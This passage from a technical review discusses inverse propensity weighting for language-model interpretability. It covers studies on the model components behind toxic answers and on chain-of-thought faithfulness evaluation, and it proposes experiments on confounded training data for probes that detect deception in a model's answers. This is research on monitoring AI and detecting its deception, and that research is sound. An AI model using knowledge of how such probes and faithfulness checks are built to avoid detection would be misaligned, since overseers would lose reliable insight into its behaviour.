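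Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) used weights for a different purpose in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*. They wanted to find which parts of a language model are responsible for toxic answers, and worried that the topic of conversation might mislead them. For instance, a part that responds to politics could look responsible for toxicity if political questions get more toxic answers.

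Fotouhi and colleagues estimated how much of a question's effect on the toxicity of a model's answer passes through each of the model's MLPs (the blocks in each layer that transform one token's activation at a time). They used entropy balancing to adjust for topic. In their analysis, the activations are a mediator between the question, which is the treatment, and toxicity, which is the outcome, whereas for a probe the activations are the outcome. They tested Bloomz, with 25 of these blocks, and Phi-3-mini, with 33. After the adjustment, the effect appeared to be spread over more blocks, especially in Bloomz.

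The size of that change is puzzling, because topic hardly predicted toxicity and removing such a weak association should not change much. Fotouhi and colleagues grouped the questions into three topics, and 8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5% of Bloomz's answers in them were toxic. Whatever the sizes of the groups, topic explains less than 0.2% of the variation in toxicity, compared with 36% for length and deception in the 1,000 prompts.

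Some of the change may therefore come from the estimation. The questions determine the activations, which threatens the positivity assumption, so Fotouhi and colleagues reduced the questions and activations to 25 dimensions each and capped the most extreme 5% of values at each end. They call the experiments preliminary and leave to future work the important check of whether toxicity falls when the blocks they identified are switched off.

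### Near misses

Another 2026 study, *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, shows how much bias can remain after propensity weighting, using a case where the result could be checked. Tests of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful often keep only the questions the model answered correctly, which can distort the results. The rate for all questions was known to be 50.7%, and the filtered rate was about 7.4 percentage points too high.

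Weighting the correct answers by the inverse of their probability of being correct, given the number of reasoning steps, removed only 23% of the error. Estimating the probabilities separately for each group of questions, without a logistic model, removed 34%. The largest weight was 3.83 and the effective sample size was 472, so extreme weights do not explain the remaining error. The number of steps probably captures only part of what makes a question both easier to answer and more likely to show faithful reasoning. Length may also capture only part of how deceptive prompts differ from honest ones.

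*FAST* (2022) uses inverse propensity scores to train text generators. A classifier estimates how likely a text is to have an attribute given its context, and the method resamples the data so that rare combinations of context and attribute appear more often. The context comes before the text, so it is less likely to reveal the label than a summary of the text would be. A probe for deception in a model's answers could likewise base its propensity scores on the question alone.

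Unlike propensity weights, class weights like those Stromberg and colleagues tested depend only on the label, so they correct for how often each label occurs but not for a confound. In the 1,000 prompts, the classes are equally large, so every class weight would be 1 and four fifths of the deceptive prompts would still be long.

### The experiment nobody has run

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have weighted a language-model probe's training examples by inverse propensity scores and measured the effect. The experiment would take little compute, because researchers can run the model once and reuse its activations for every probe.

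It should start with a large pool of texts that covers all four cells, like the passages generated for the feature-strength experiment. Researchers could then draw confounded training sets from the pool while keeping enough balanced data to know the right answer. For training sets of 1,000 prompts in cells of 400, 100, 100 and 400, these comparisons would be the most informative:

| Training data | What it would show |
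|---|---|
| All 1,000 prompts, no weights | How much the confound affects the probe |
| All 1,000 prompts, stabilised weights | What weighting changes |
| The same weights, shuffled among prompts with the same label | Whether unequal weights matter without balance |
| 100 prompts from each cell | Whether subsampling works better than weighting |
| 400 prompts chosen at random | How much accuracy comes from having more data |
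| 160 prompts from each cell | What weighting could achieve at best, given its effective sample size of 640 |

Each comparison should include a mean-difference probe, a support vector machine, and logistic regression with several strengths of penalty. Researchers could also vary the number of prompts to test whether dimension explains why the brain-imaging studies disagree. With 2,048-dimensional activations, going from 1,000 to 20,000 prompts lowers the number of dimensions per prompt from about 2 to 0.1. If dimension is the explanation, weights should affect the mean-difference probe at every training-set size, but should affect a lightly penalised logistic regression only at the larger sizes.

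The result could depend on the choice of measure. Linn and colleagues judged each method by its distance from a reference direction, which works well with 100 features. But in the 5,120-dimensional example, the unweighted mean difference has a cosine of about 0.20 with $u$, and the weighted one about 0.17. Weighting removes the length part completely, but the noise it adds is larger than the confound it removes, so it looks harmful by this measure. Confound sensitivity and accuracy in each cell would show the improvement, given about 400 test prompts per cell.

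A second stage should use an existing deception dataset. Nobody chose the confounds in such a dataset, so the propensity scores have to come from a model of length, topic and format. Researchers would still need to write new test prompts for the small cells, such as short lies and long honest answers. If weighting worked on the generated texts but failed here, the likely causes would be an inaccurate propensity model, too few prompts in the small cells, or a confound that nobody recorded. To help distinguish these causes, researchers could add one recorded property at a time to the propensity model and check the balance and the effective sample size after each addition.
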